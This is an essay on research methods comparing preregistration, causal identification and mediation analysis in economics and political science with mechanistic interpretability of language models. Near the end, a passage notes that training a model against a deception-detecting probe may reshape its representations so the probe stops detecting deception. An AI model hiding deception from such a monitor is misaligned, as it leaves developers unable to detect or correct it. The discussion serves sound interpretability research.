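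One likely reason is that many plans are too vague to constrain anyone. *Pre-Analysis Plans* (Ofosu and Posner, 2023) sampled 195 plans that political scientists and economists had registered between 2011 and 2016, 93 of which had led to a paper. Most plans clearly defined the treatment (93%) and the main outcome (77%). But 44% left it unclear how many control variables the researchers would use, only 68% spelled out the statistical model, and only 8% stated how outliers would be handled. In fourteen cases (19%), the paper used a different model from the plan, and only one of those papers mentioned the change.

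The largest study of preregistration's effects comes from economics. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined all 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its result counts as significant. Frequent p-hacking would put suspiciously many published results just past the significance threshold. They found no meaningful difference between preregistered studies and the rest, but significantly less p-hacking in preregistered studies with a complete plan. In the later journal version, they observe that registration often comes with no plan, or with too little detail to restrict what researchers do afterwards.

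The benefit of preregistration probably comes from the detail of the plan rather than the act of registering it, although careful researchers may simply be more likely to write complete plans. Ofosu and Posner stress this difficulty, which affects every comparison between researchers who choose to preregister and those who do not.

### Weak theories and lost discoveries

Critics rightly object that preregistration does nothing for a weak theory. Humphreys and colleagues themselves give the example of a researcher who plans to measure 20 outcomes and declare a treatment effective if any one of them is significant. A researcher who registers this rule and follows it has not fished, yet if the outcomes are independent, a useless treatment has a 64% chance of passing. Casey and colleagues suggest that writing a plan makes people think harder about their hypotheses, which seems plausible, but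 a researcher can still register a bad plan. Preregistration assures readers that the researcher did not choose a test for its result, but they still have to judge whether the test was good.

The objection about exploration is more serious. Ofosu and Posner surveyed researchers and found that writing a plan most commonly took two to four weeks per study, and more than a quarter of respondents spent over a month. Researchers also learn things during a study. Casey and colleagues did not think to list business training as a possible use of a grant in their first survey, but it turned out to be a popular choice. In *Fisheries Management* (2013), a response to the proposal by Humphreys and colleagues, the political scientist David Laitin credited them with recognising that a rigidly enforced regime would reduce scientific learning.

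The usual reply, that researchers may explore freely if they label the work as exploration, answers most of the objection. In Humphreys and colleagues' model, binding registration does worse than voluntary registration when nobody fishes for favorable results, because it stops honest researchers from switching to a better test. But they concede that registration may also discourage people from testing unlikely ideas, since a null result is harder to salvage by changing the analysis.

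Preregistering an entire study would seriously constrain interpretability research, because researchers rarely know at the outset which parts of a network matter. Nobody could have listed the attention heads in the indirect object identification circuit before searching for them. It makes more sense to search freely and then preregister the follow-up tests, such as a test of whether a head that seems to copy names also does so on a new kind of sentence.

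### Experiments on how AI agents behave

Vaccaro's proposal is the most developed attempt to bring preregistration to AI research. It covers experiments on a language model's behaviour, but not claims about its internals. In these experiments, researchers give the model a questionnaire, game or dilemma and study its answers, much as a psychologist would with a person.

To show why preregistration is needed, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number seen earlier. The design combined nine models, three system prompts (general instructions given before the question), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 versions of one experiment, each of them defensible. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people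 typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that language models anchor as people do, that they do not anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. The researcher could even report a consistent effect "across three model families" by selecting three models that showed it.

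Researchers using Vaccaro's template specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and the rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. They also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and which models they tested. To claim that a result is robust, they list every variation in advance and report them all.

The economist John Horton and colleagues had already argued against preregistering such experiments, seeing little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions people try. Vaccaro compares these experiments to reviews of published research, which anyone can redo at almost no cost and which researchers now routinely register. Vaccaro is right about the need, but the reply does not solve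 a problem that follows from Horton's point. Someone who can run an experiment in 30 seconds can also run it before registering it. Vaccaro acknowledges this danger and relies on researchers to disclose pilot work, adding that dishonest researchers can always lie.

### Registered predictions about internals

A few people have tried preregistering claims about model internals. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout describes a 2023 project on a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. The team recorded its members' predictions during the project. Before publishing, it invited readers to predict too, and promised to release the results whatever they were. One question was how likely a probe halfway through the network was to locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy. That is a good question because anyone can check the answer. Other questions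 were about what the team would "conclude", and one reader refused to give a number, replying "conclude what you want". Another reader warned that conversations with the team might already have given some answers away.

A much stricter attempt appeared on a forum in June 2026. Its author trained small transformers, the largest with 13 million parameters, on seven kinds of sequence, including board games, music and city routes. The hypothesis was that a network's activations contain a piece of information if and only if the network needs it to predict the next token. For two of the seven kinds of sequence, the author committed numerical predictions to a public code repository before obtaining the data or training the networks. The author measured the gap in accuracy between a probe on the trained network and a probe on an untrained one, and a gap above 0.10 would count as evidence that the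 information was there.

In the maze task, a network needs information about its current position and its destination, but not about its starting square. The author therefore predicted a gap of at most 0.10 for the starting square. The gap was 0.152, so the prediction failed.

The author then weakened the hypothesis to say that transformers also carry information about early inputs forward, whether or not they need it. This led to two predictions about logs of visits to a website. The size of the first response in a session should be readable later, because it is an early input. The running count of large responses should not be readable, because the network would have to compute it and did not need it. The first prediction succeeded, with a gap of 0.168, but the second failed, with a gap of 0.291. The author suspected that the probe might be reading the position in the session instead of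 the count, and added a control for this after seeing the result. The gap fell to 0.220, still more than twice the limit.

These are toy networks, and the successful prediction may be close to obvious, as the author admitted, since the architecture is built to pass inputs along. The record of how the hypothesis changed is more valuable. Without the dated predictions, the author could have presented the revised hypothesis as the original one and the website result as its confirmation. (A sceptic might add that the date on a commit comes from the author's own computer, so the hosting site's record of when the file arrived is better evidence.)

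Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* builds preregistration into a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers the standard the prediction must meet, and only then generates test data from networks that were not used to form the idea. The researcher then intervenes on the supposed mechanism, with controls, and finally checks whether the claim still holds under new conditions without readjusting any settings.

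Bugaud applied preregistration to Elman networks, an early, simple design that processes a sequence one step at a time. The claim concerned dimensions of the network's internal state that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 fresh networks, blind predictions scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the registered threshold, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the weights behind the mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 trials.

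Of the 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet their registered thresholds, whereas most published work on circuits reports only the hypotheses that passed. The procedure may not go as smoothly on language models, because their backup components can hide the effect of an intervention.

Researchers can register how many measurements they will take as well as the claim they will test. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows how to use a small pilot to estimate the number of measurements needed to tell one mechanism from another. Registering that number in advance, as researchers do for clinical trials, makes it harder to keep sampling until the answer looks right.

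### When the researcher could already know the answer

A date stamp shows when a document existed, but not what its author knew at the time. This hardly mattered in Sierra Leone, because in October 2005 the programme had not started and there were no results to know. With a public model like GPT-2 small, a researcher could run an experiment, register the result as a prediction and repeat the experiment to confirm it, all in one day, and the public record would show nothing wrong. The proposal by Humphreys and colleagues applied only to data that researchers did not yet have, so it would not cover most work on released models.

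Psychologists can run secret pilots too, but they gain less from them than researchers who study AI models do. If psychologists register a fluke from a pilot and then run the study on new people, the fluke will probably disappear. Rerunning an experiment on a model with the same weights and prompts gives the same number, apart from rounding, so a prediction copied from a private run cannot fail.

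Suppose a researcher privately tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of passing if the claim is false, and registers one that passes. The chance that a false claim gets through rises from 5% to 64%, and a true claim is almost certain to get through. If half of all claims are true, then by the formula given earlier, about 0.64/1.64, or 39%, of registered successes are false, up from 6%. Overlap between the analyses would usually lower this figure. Testing on fresh prompts would expose only the flukes that depended on particular sentences.

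All of this can happen without dishonesty. Someone who has worked with a model for six months has seen hundreds of results and written down few of them. When that person registers a prediction, it may feel like a guess but draw heavily on a half-remembered plot.

A registered failure is much more believable than a registered success, since a researcher who had already seen the results would be unlikely to register a prediction that was about to fail. So the two failed predictions in the forum study are quite convincing without further checks, while believing the successful one requires trusting the author. Similarly, Bugaud's 13 rejections lend some credibility to the two hypotheses that survived. How many failures a researcher has on record probably matters more than whether they preregistered a success.

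Statistical methods can also solve some of the problems that a date stamp cannot. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the sample size beforehand, and it is misleading if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers intervals for circuit experiments that remain valid however often someone checks. The method also requires the researcher to state which inputs and interventions the score averages over. Applied to circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support. The intervals account for repeated checks of one quantity, but not for privately trying several quantities and reporting the best.

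### Making the result unknown again

Researchers can best show that their predictions came before the results by registering predictions about a network that nobody has trained yet, as Neumark did with wage data that nobody had seen. This works well if training is expensive or if someone else is doing it. Outside researchers could register predictions about a large model while a company is still training it, and nobody would suspect them of having checked the results first. It works badly for networks like those in the forum study, which are small enough to train privately before registering. It also works badly for the company's own staff, who can examine the model throughout training.

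A researcher who preregisters a prediction about a model's internals before training has to register a procedure for finding a head and predict what the procedure will find. It makes no sense to predict that a particular head, such as the seventh in layer nine, will copy names, because the weights are still random. If the last three models in a series all had a certain kind of head, predicting that the fourth will also have one is safe and proves almost nothing about why the head is there.

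For smaller networks, researchers can repeat the training with new random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a network's random starting weights and, usually, the order of its training data. Networks with different seeds may perform equally well and still differ inside, so this is a demanding test of a claim about their internals. But researchers can still cheat if they pick the seeds themselves. If a false claim happens to hold for one seed in 20, someone who trains a few dozen networks in private will probably find a seed that supports it and can register that one. A simple fix is to take the seeds from a public lottery drawn after the registration date. Researchers can then use private training only to estimate how often the claim holds.

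Using new seeds shifts the test from one particular network to the population of networks trained the same way. Bugaud presents the procedure as one for claims about such populations, and 300 fresh networks are the right evidence for a claim like "networks trained this way develop this mechanism", but poor evidence about any one network. A company that wants to know whether its own model hides information from users learns little from finding that most other models trained the same way would not.

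The most complete solution is to let a third party hold the test model. The researcher would develop an explanation on a public network, then send a registered plan and the code to an institution that keeps a sibling network secret. The institution would run the code once and publish the result. Machine learning researchers already accept a version of this when they hide part of their data for a final test. The institution would have to limit how often each team can submit, because each published result reveals something about the hidden network, and after enough submissions teams could fit their explanations to it. Someone would also have to pay to train a network that researchers may not inspect. AI companies already hold unreleased models, but they are not ideal custodians because they have an interest in what the tests find.

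This still leaves claims about particular models that are already public, including the indirect object circuit. The best substitute is to let a critic design the test. The researcher registers the circuit and what each part is supposed to do, and the critic then chooses the prompts, the metric and the kind of ablation. Even thousands of earlier private experiments then matter little, because the researcher could be confident of passing only after trying everything a hostile critic might think of, and people ought to test circuits that thoroughly anyway.

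## Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A researcher could preregister a correct prediction that removing an attention head will lower a model's score and still be wrong about what the head does. Inferring the head's function from the lower score requires assumptions, which economists and political scientists increasingly expect authors to state.

### Identification and validation

Suppose people who took a job-training course earn more a year later than people who did not. The course may have raised their earnings, or more ambitious people may have signed up. Surveying ten million people would give a very precise measure of the difference but would not show which explanation is right, because both fit the same data. Economists say that such data do not identify the effect of the course. If the organisers had filled the places by lottery, ambition would be about equal in the two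 groups, and the difference in earnings would measure the effect.

Evidence identifies an effect when it leaves only one possible answer, given a set of stated assumptions called identification assumptions. In the lottery, one of these is that losing did not itself change anyone's earnings, for example by discouraging people from looking for work. Joshi and colleagues use "estimand" for the exact quantity that would answer the question and "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a researcher looking for where a model represents sentiment may find something that tracks both, and more data of the same kind will not separate them.

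In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) distinguish validation, which describes what happened when researchers intervened, from identification, which requires a reason why that result singles out one mechanism. The 87% faithfulness of the indirect object circuit is a validation score. To conclude that the intact network does the task the same way the circuit does, one has to assume, among other things, that ablating everything else did not make the network work in a way it normally doesn't.

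### How economists came to state their assumptions

Until the 1990s, economists commonly estimated causal effects by regression. They predicted an outcome from many variables at once and read each variable's coefficient as its effect on the outcome. In 1983 Edward Leamer argued that such results were often fragile, because they changed with the choice of variables. In 1986 Robert LaLonde found that regression estimates of a training programme's effect could differ sharply from the results of an experiment.

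Some economists responded by looking for situations in which chance, a rule or a policy determined who received a treatment. In a 1994 study, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. The comparison works if employment in the two states would have moved in parallel without the rise. A critic can dispute that assumption and check whether the two states moved in parallel before the rise. A regression with twenty variables is much harder to dispute when no reason is given for treating its coefficients as effects.

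This change is known as the credibility revolution. Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, measured how far it had spread by having a language model, GPT-4o, classify 91,632 articles published in 156 journals between 2003 and 2023. They distinguished design-based studies, which rely on how people or places came to receive a treatment, from model-based studies, which rely mainly on the statistical model being right. Among quantitative studies that tried to explain something, the design-based share rose from 15% to 40%, and the model-based share fell from 57% to 39%. Survey experiments, in which researchers vary what respondents read, made up 44% of the design-based studies in 2023. Without them, the design-based share rose only from 12% to 27%. Torreblanca and colleagues call this a partial reform. (The classifier agreed with human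 coders on the research design in 73% of a sample of papers, so the exact figures are rough.)

Stating assumptions became much more common in political science than testing them. More than 90% of design-based papers stated their identification assumptions, but only about a fifth of the observational ones reported a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. The 90% figure is somewhat circular because Torreblanca and colleagues counted a paper as design-based partly for stating such assumptions, but most model-based papers stated theirs too. The study recorded what papers reported and did not judge whether the assumptions were true, so it cannot show that the published findings became more reliable.

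### Direct and indirect effects

Assigning a treatment by lottery can show that it works without showing how. To learn how, social scientists use causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. Interpretability researchers ask much the same question when they study whether an attention head carries information from the prompt to the answer.

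Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, explain the method with an experiment on immigration. Ted Brader and colleagues showed people news stories about immigrants and concluded that threatening stories about Latino immigrants increased opposition to immigration by making people anxious. In a simplified version, T = 1 if a person sees the threatening story and T = 0 if they see an unrelated one. M(t) is the anxiety the person would feel under story t, and Y(t, m) is the opposition they would express after story t with anxiety m. The total effect for one person is

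Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The indirect effect changes only the anxiety and keeps the story the same:

δ(t) = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)).

The direct effect changes only the story and keeps the anxiety the same:

ζ(t) = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)).

Suppose a woman's opposition would be 3 on a seven-point scale after the unrelated story and 6 after the threatening one. If she saw the threatening story but felt only as anxious as the unrelated story would make her, her opposition would be 4. The total effect is 3 points, of which 2 pass through anxiety (6 − 4) and 1 does not (4 − 3). In general, the total effect equals δ(1) + ζ(0).

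The 4 is Y(1, M(0)), the opinion a person would have if they saw one story but felt the anxiety the other would have caused. Nobody can observe this opinion, even when the stories are assigned at random, because each person feels the anxiety caused by the story they saw. Researchers therefore need an assumption that lets them estimate it from other people's answers.

Imai and colleagues use an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts:

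1. {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T | X = x
2. Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

Here ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and X stands for characteristics measured before the experiment, such as age. The first line means that, among people with the same X, the story a person gets is unrelated to how they would react. Random assignment guarantees this. The second line means that, among people with the same X who saw the same story, anxiety is as good as random. This is a strong assumption, because people with a fearful disposition may be both more anxious and more opposed to immigration. Anxiety would then seem to cause the opposition even if it had no effect. Measuring fearfulness beforehand would solve that problem, but the assumption also fails if the story changes people's beliefs about the cost of immigration and those beliefs affect both anxiety and opinion. Adjusting for the beliefs would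 not fix this, since X may include only things the story could not have changed.

If the assumption holds, the average indirect effect can be calculated from ordinary data, as Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*. For a mediator with a few possible values, and leaving out X, the formula is

δ̄(t) = Σₘ E(Y | M = m, T = t) × [P(M = m | T = 1) − P(M = m | T = 0)].

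If the story raises the share of anxious people from 40% to 60%, and anxious viewers score 1.5 points higher on opposition than calm viewers of the same story, the estimated average indirect effect is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. That number is a causal effect only if the assumption in the second line is true, which no data from the experiment can confirm.

### Why two experiments do not add up to a mechanism

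The assumption is still needed even if one experiment shows that the story causes anxiety and another shows that anxiety causes opposition. Imai and colleagues constructed a population in which two such experiments give the wrong answer. The table adapts their example to the immigration study.

| Share of people | Anxious after the threatening story? | Anxious after the unrelated story? | Opposed if anxious? | Opposed if calm? | Change in opposition through anxiety |
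|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | No | No | Yes | −1 |
| 30% | No | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| 10% | No | Yes | No | Yes | +1 |
| 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

The threatening story raises the share of anxious people from 40% to 60%. Making everyone anxious instead of calm would raise the share opposed from 40% to 60%. Both experiments would find an increase of 20 percentage points, yet the story lowers the share opposed by 20 points through its effect on anxiety. This happens because the people whom the story makes anxious are the ones whom anxiety makes less opposed.

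The political scientists Green, Ha and Bullock (2010) had already argued, in *Enough Already about "Black Box" Experiments*, that the usual statistical methods for studying mediation are flawed, and that even sophisticated experiments cannot reveal mediation without strong assumptions. They thought that studying it would take a long programme of experiments rather than a single study. In a companion article for psychologists, *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), they welcomed experiments that manipulate the mediator but described three threats that even those experiments cannot overcome.

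Imai and colleagues accepted most of this but thought mechanisms were too important to give up on. They offered a general way to estimate indirect effects, research designs that need weaker assumptions, and a sensitivity analysis that calculates how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. If a slightly fearful disposition could erase the effect, readers should not believe it.

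The two sides disagree less about the logic than about what to publish before a mechanism is settled. Green and colleagues are right that one study will rarely settle a mechanism, and Imai and colleagues concede that no statistical method can recover information that the data do not contain. But a programme of experiments has to start somewhere, and if researchers state their weakest assumption and test how much the estimate changes when it is violated, the next researcher knows what to challenge. This sensitivity analysis is the part that interpretability researchers could most usefully copy, although imitators see it as a formality.

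 (A me-tooist here is someone who runs the analysis only because other people do.)

### What changes inside a network

In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the neurons and attention heads of language models, and Mueller and colleagues credit them with popularising causal methods in interpretability. These methods suit networks well because activation patching lets researchers measure Y(1, M(0)), which nobody can observe in a person. They patch a head's output from prompt 0 into a run on prompt 1. They can do this for every prompt separately, which also avoids the trap in the table.

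Most confounding also disappears, because the experimenter sets the head's output and so no hidden disposition can affect both the head and the answer. Confounding remains a problem for probes. Prompts can also introduce it. If two prompts differ in length as well as in the order of the names, a patch may carry both differences.

Other assumptions become harder to defend. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto note that their notation assumes the outcome depends on the mediator's value, not on how that value came about. This assumption could fail if people react differently to anxiety induced by a researcher than to anxiety that arose naturally. A network meets the condition in a literal sense, since later layers receive only numbers. But a patched activation comes from one prompt and the rest of the network's state from another, so the experiment may correctly measure the model's behavior under a combination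 that never occurs on any real input.

Other parts of the network may also compensate for the change, as the backup name movers do, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score, and later heads add 1.5 points more than usual when it is removed. Ablating the head then lowers the score by only 0.5, and a researcher may dismiss it as unimportant. Hu and colleagues cite work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showing that self-repair is partial and varies from one input to another, so no fixed correction will account for it. Silencing a component can also make it look more important than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region, which suggests that the sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits as well.

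Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role because the size of an ablation's effect depends on both the ablated part and how everything after it responds. In the example of the 2-point head, holding the later heads at their normal output would show the full 2 points.

Several pathways may also be able to produce the behaviour independently. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a successful patch as evidence that changing a part is sufficient to shift the output, but not that the part is necessary. They recommend testing in both directions, by restoring the part in a disrupted run and by disrupting it in a normal one. They also hold that claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt are largely unverifiable. That seems too pessimistic for single activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the part removed and observe the output. The warning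 is fair for concepts such as honesty, since nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would remove honesty and nothing else.

### A patch that created its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. They studied patches that change an activation along a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers. If v is a direction of length one, and p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in the activations from prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

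patched activation = activation_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

Copying the amount of a direction v from a model's activations on one prompt into its activations on another can change the answer only if that amount differs between the prompts and later parts of the network respond to v. Both conditions can hold when v is the sum of two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the prompts but nothing later responds to it. Later parts would respond to the other direction, but it is dormant and never varies on real inputs. Researchers naturally infer from a changed answer that v carries the information, and in this case they can be wrong.

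The smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Without patching, only the third unit contributes to the output. If the input is 1 and we patch in an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if the input had been 5, although the patch left the third unit unchanged and instead activated the second, which is zero for every input without patching.

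Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. They looked for the signal that carries the order of the two names to the name mover heads. They used a search method to train two directions to change the model's answer when patched. One was in an MLP that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant, and the other was in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A figure above 100% means that the model, on average, preferred the wrong name.

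| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect while patching everything had almost none, and most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that nothing downstream can read. The residual stream direction passed the same checks and closely matched the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive. The MLP result held when Makelov and colleagues tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so better validation of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

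Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They noted that the MLP patch changed the model's actual answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one part of the model rarely decides the answer alone, and that three parts with effects this large would together reverse the answer.

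Wu and colleagues also argued that the test rejects good directions. In the copying network, they removed the disconnected part from the third unit's direction, which carries the signal, and found that only 20% of the effect remained. They got this figure by leaving the shortened direction at less than length one. If it is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output changes from 1 to 5 and the whole effect remains. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, so the copying network can't show who is right. The evidence from GPT-2 is better, especially the −8%. The MLP could still contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in every MLP that lies between two communicating parts, and it would be strange if all of those MLPs held cancelling signals.

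Wu and colleagues are right that the patch revealed a fact about the network's geometry, but it did not show how the model normally tells the names apart. A researcher who had written down the assumption "this patch does not open a pathway that the model leaves unused" would have known to check it.

### What interpretability papers disclose

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions in part and four not at all. Eight relied at least partly on a validation score in place of an argument for identification. The other two, including the one by Makelov and colleagues, were about how methods fail. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and used a single coder, so they do not present the counts as estimates for the whole field.

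Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers, who again found no section dedicated to assumptions in any of them. This is very weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which don't show what sections a paper has. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions at all, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, since clear disclosures would be easy to code, but unclear coding rules could equally explain it.

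The paper is careless in places. It gives the indirect object circuit 10 heads instead of 26, and faults Wang and colleagues for not engaging with an objection that Makelov and colleagues published a year later. Its proposal does not depend on the audit, though. Authors who make causal claims would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
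3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
4. give, for each core assumption, a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it;
5. discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions for the indirect object circuit: that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the difference in logits captures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had tested the first and found evidence against it in their worst-case search. Under the rule, they would also have had to say how this affected their claim, perhaps by claiming to have found *a* set of heads that can do the task rather than the set that does it.

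Authors can often fix such a gap by weakening a sentence. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Much of the problem came from the choice of verb. A researcher who has only trained a probe may write that a layer "encodes" a concept, and readers may take this to mean that the model uses it. The count is approximate because Joshi and colleagues had to assign a strength to each verb, and some authors use "encodes" to mean only that a probe succeeded.

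### Whether exploratory work needs the same standard

Many interpretability researchers would reply that their work is exploratory and that a young field should not have to defend every assumption before it has found anything. Some add that they are engineers who need methods that work. In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Successes include using concepts extracted from a chess program to improve grandmasters' play and making language models refuse requests by adding a direction to their activations.

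Joshi and colleagues accept that such evidence may be enough for exploration, but not for safety-critical systems. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. An engineer who relies on a method outside the conditions in which it was tested is making an identification assumption, even if unstated, that whatever made the method work will still be present.

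The exploratory reply is right about the search for candidate mechanisms. Makelov and colleagues could not have listed the danger of dormant pathways before somebody had tried patching directions, and a required list of assumptions in the early papers would probably have omitted it. Lin and Liu's rule allows for this because it applies only to papers that make causal claims. Researchers who report that a patch reduced refusals on 500 prompts should list the prompts and give the size of the reduction. If they also claim that the patched heads *cause* refusals, they should explain why the effect could not have come from a pathway that the patch opened.

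Lin and Liu acknowledge a more practical worry, that authors will paste in the same three assumptions every time. They might, judging by figures from political science, where far more authors state assumptions than run placebo tests. Reviewers would therefore do better to insist on one serious test of the weakest assumption than on a complete list. In patching studies, that test often takes little work. Makelov and colleagues only had to patch the whole MLP and compare the results.

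## Predicting the effect of an intervention nobody has tried

In an out-of-sample intervention test, a researcher uses an explanation to predict the effect of a change that was not used to develop the explanation, then makes the change. The researcher might remove two attention heads together after removing them only one at a time, or reword a prompt in a new way.

Predicting the effect of an untried intervention is a harder test than predicting results on new data of the same kind. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets up a benchmark for methods of finding circuits. It includes a private test set of indirect object sentences whose names and objects appear nowhere in the public data, so nobody can do well on it by memorising names. But the benchmark evaluates every circuit in the same way, by replacing activations outside the circuit with activations from a matching altered prompt.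 A high score therefore shows that a circuit works on new sentences under that intervention, but not how it would behave under a different one.

Suppose a model answers 85% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Removing head A costs it 5 percentage points of accuracy, and so does removing head B. On one account, the heads make separate contributions, so removing both should cost 10 points. On another, both do the same indispensable job and either can cover for the other almost perfectly. Removing both would then leave the model guessing, at 25%, which is a loss of 60 points. Both accounts fit the results so far, and they would still fit if the researcher repeated the single removals on a million new questions. Only removing both heads can decide between them. (A loss of 30 points would count against both.)

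The researcher would also need to remove other pairs of heads as a control, because removing any two heads might severely damage the model's performance. If removing either head in those pairs lowers performance by 5 points, and removing both lowers it by 60, the original result doesn't support the backup explanation.

Researchers can choose from an almost unlimited number of untried interventions on a network. The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit form 325 pairs and more than 67 million sets, so a researcher could not have tried them all in private before registering a prediction. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, came close to testing such a prediction.

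### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists had large statistical models that forecast the economy well a few quarters ahead, and they used the same models to advise governments on policy. The models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1976, Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the models' forecasting record was no evidence for advice of this kind.

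Lucas wrote the standard approach as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, e is random shocks and θ is a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they put new values of x into the equation and kept θ the same. But θ summarises the decisions of people and firms, which depend on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes what they expect, so it changes θ as well.

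Lucas's first example was consumer spending. People spend a share k of their permanent income, which is the steady income worth as much to them as the income they expect to receive. They cannot tell whether a given rise in pay will last, so they judge from experience. In Lucas's formula, an extra dollar of income now raises spending now by

k(1 − βλ),

where β is the value people put on next period's income relative to this period's, and λ is closer to 1 the more of the past variation in income was temporary. With the invented values k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.4, people spend about 56 cents of the extra dollar. An economist could estimate that figure from decades of data and forecast well with it.

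If the government announces a single one-dollar rebate, people know it is temporary. It raises their permanent income by only 1 − β, or 5 cents, so they spend 4.5 cents of the rebate. If the government instead announces a permanent tax cut of a dollar per period, they spend 90 cents of each dollar. The estimate of 56 cents is badly wrong for both policies, and more past data would not have helped, because in the past people had to guess which changes would last.

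Lucas also explained how the models could forecast so well even though θ was unstable. Forecasters kept refitting their equations and shifting them up or down to cancel recent errors. This works for forecasting the next quarter even if the underlying relations are drifting, but it cannot help with a policy whose effects nobody has seen.

A trained network has no expectations about the person studying it, and its weights do not change when someone removes an attention head. To that extent, the critique does not apply. Removing a head may still change what later heads do, so a relation that holds when the network runs normally can fail under intervention.

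The critique applies much more directly once developers use an internal claim in training. Suppose a probe detects deception in a model's activations with 95% accuracy, and the developers then penalise the model whenever the probe detects deception. Training will adjust the weights to avoid the penalty, which might make the model honest or might change how the network represents deception so that the probe no longer detects it. The developers measured the 95% accuracy before training the network against the probe, so it is as poor a guide to the new network as the 56 cents was to the rebate.

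### Predicting the result of a trial

Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of job training checked statistical methods against a randomised trial and found that their estimates could be far from the trial's result. But *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) points out that such methods typically need data on people who took part in the programme. Methods that need those data cannot predict what a programme will do before it exists.

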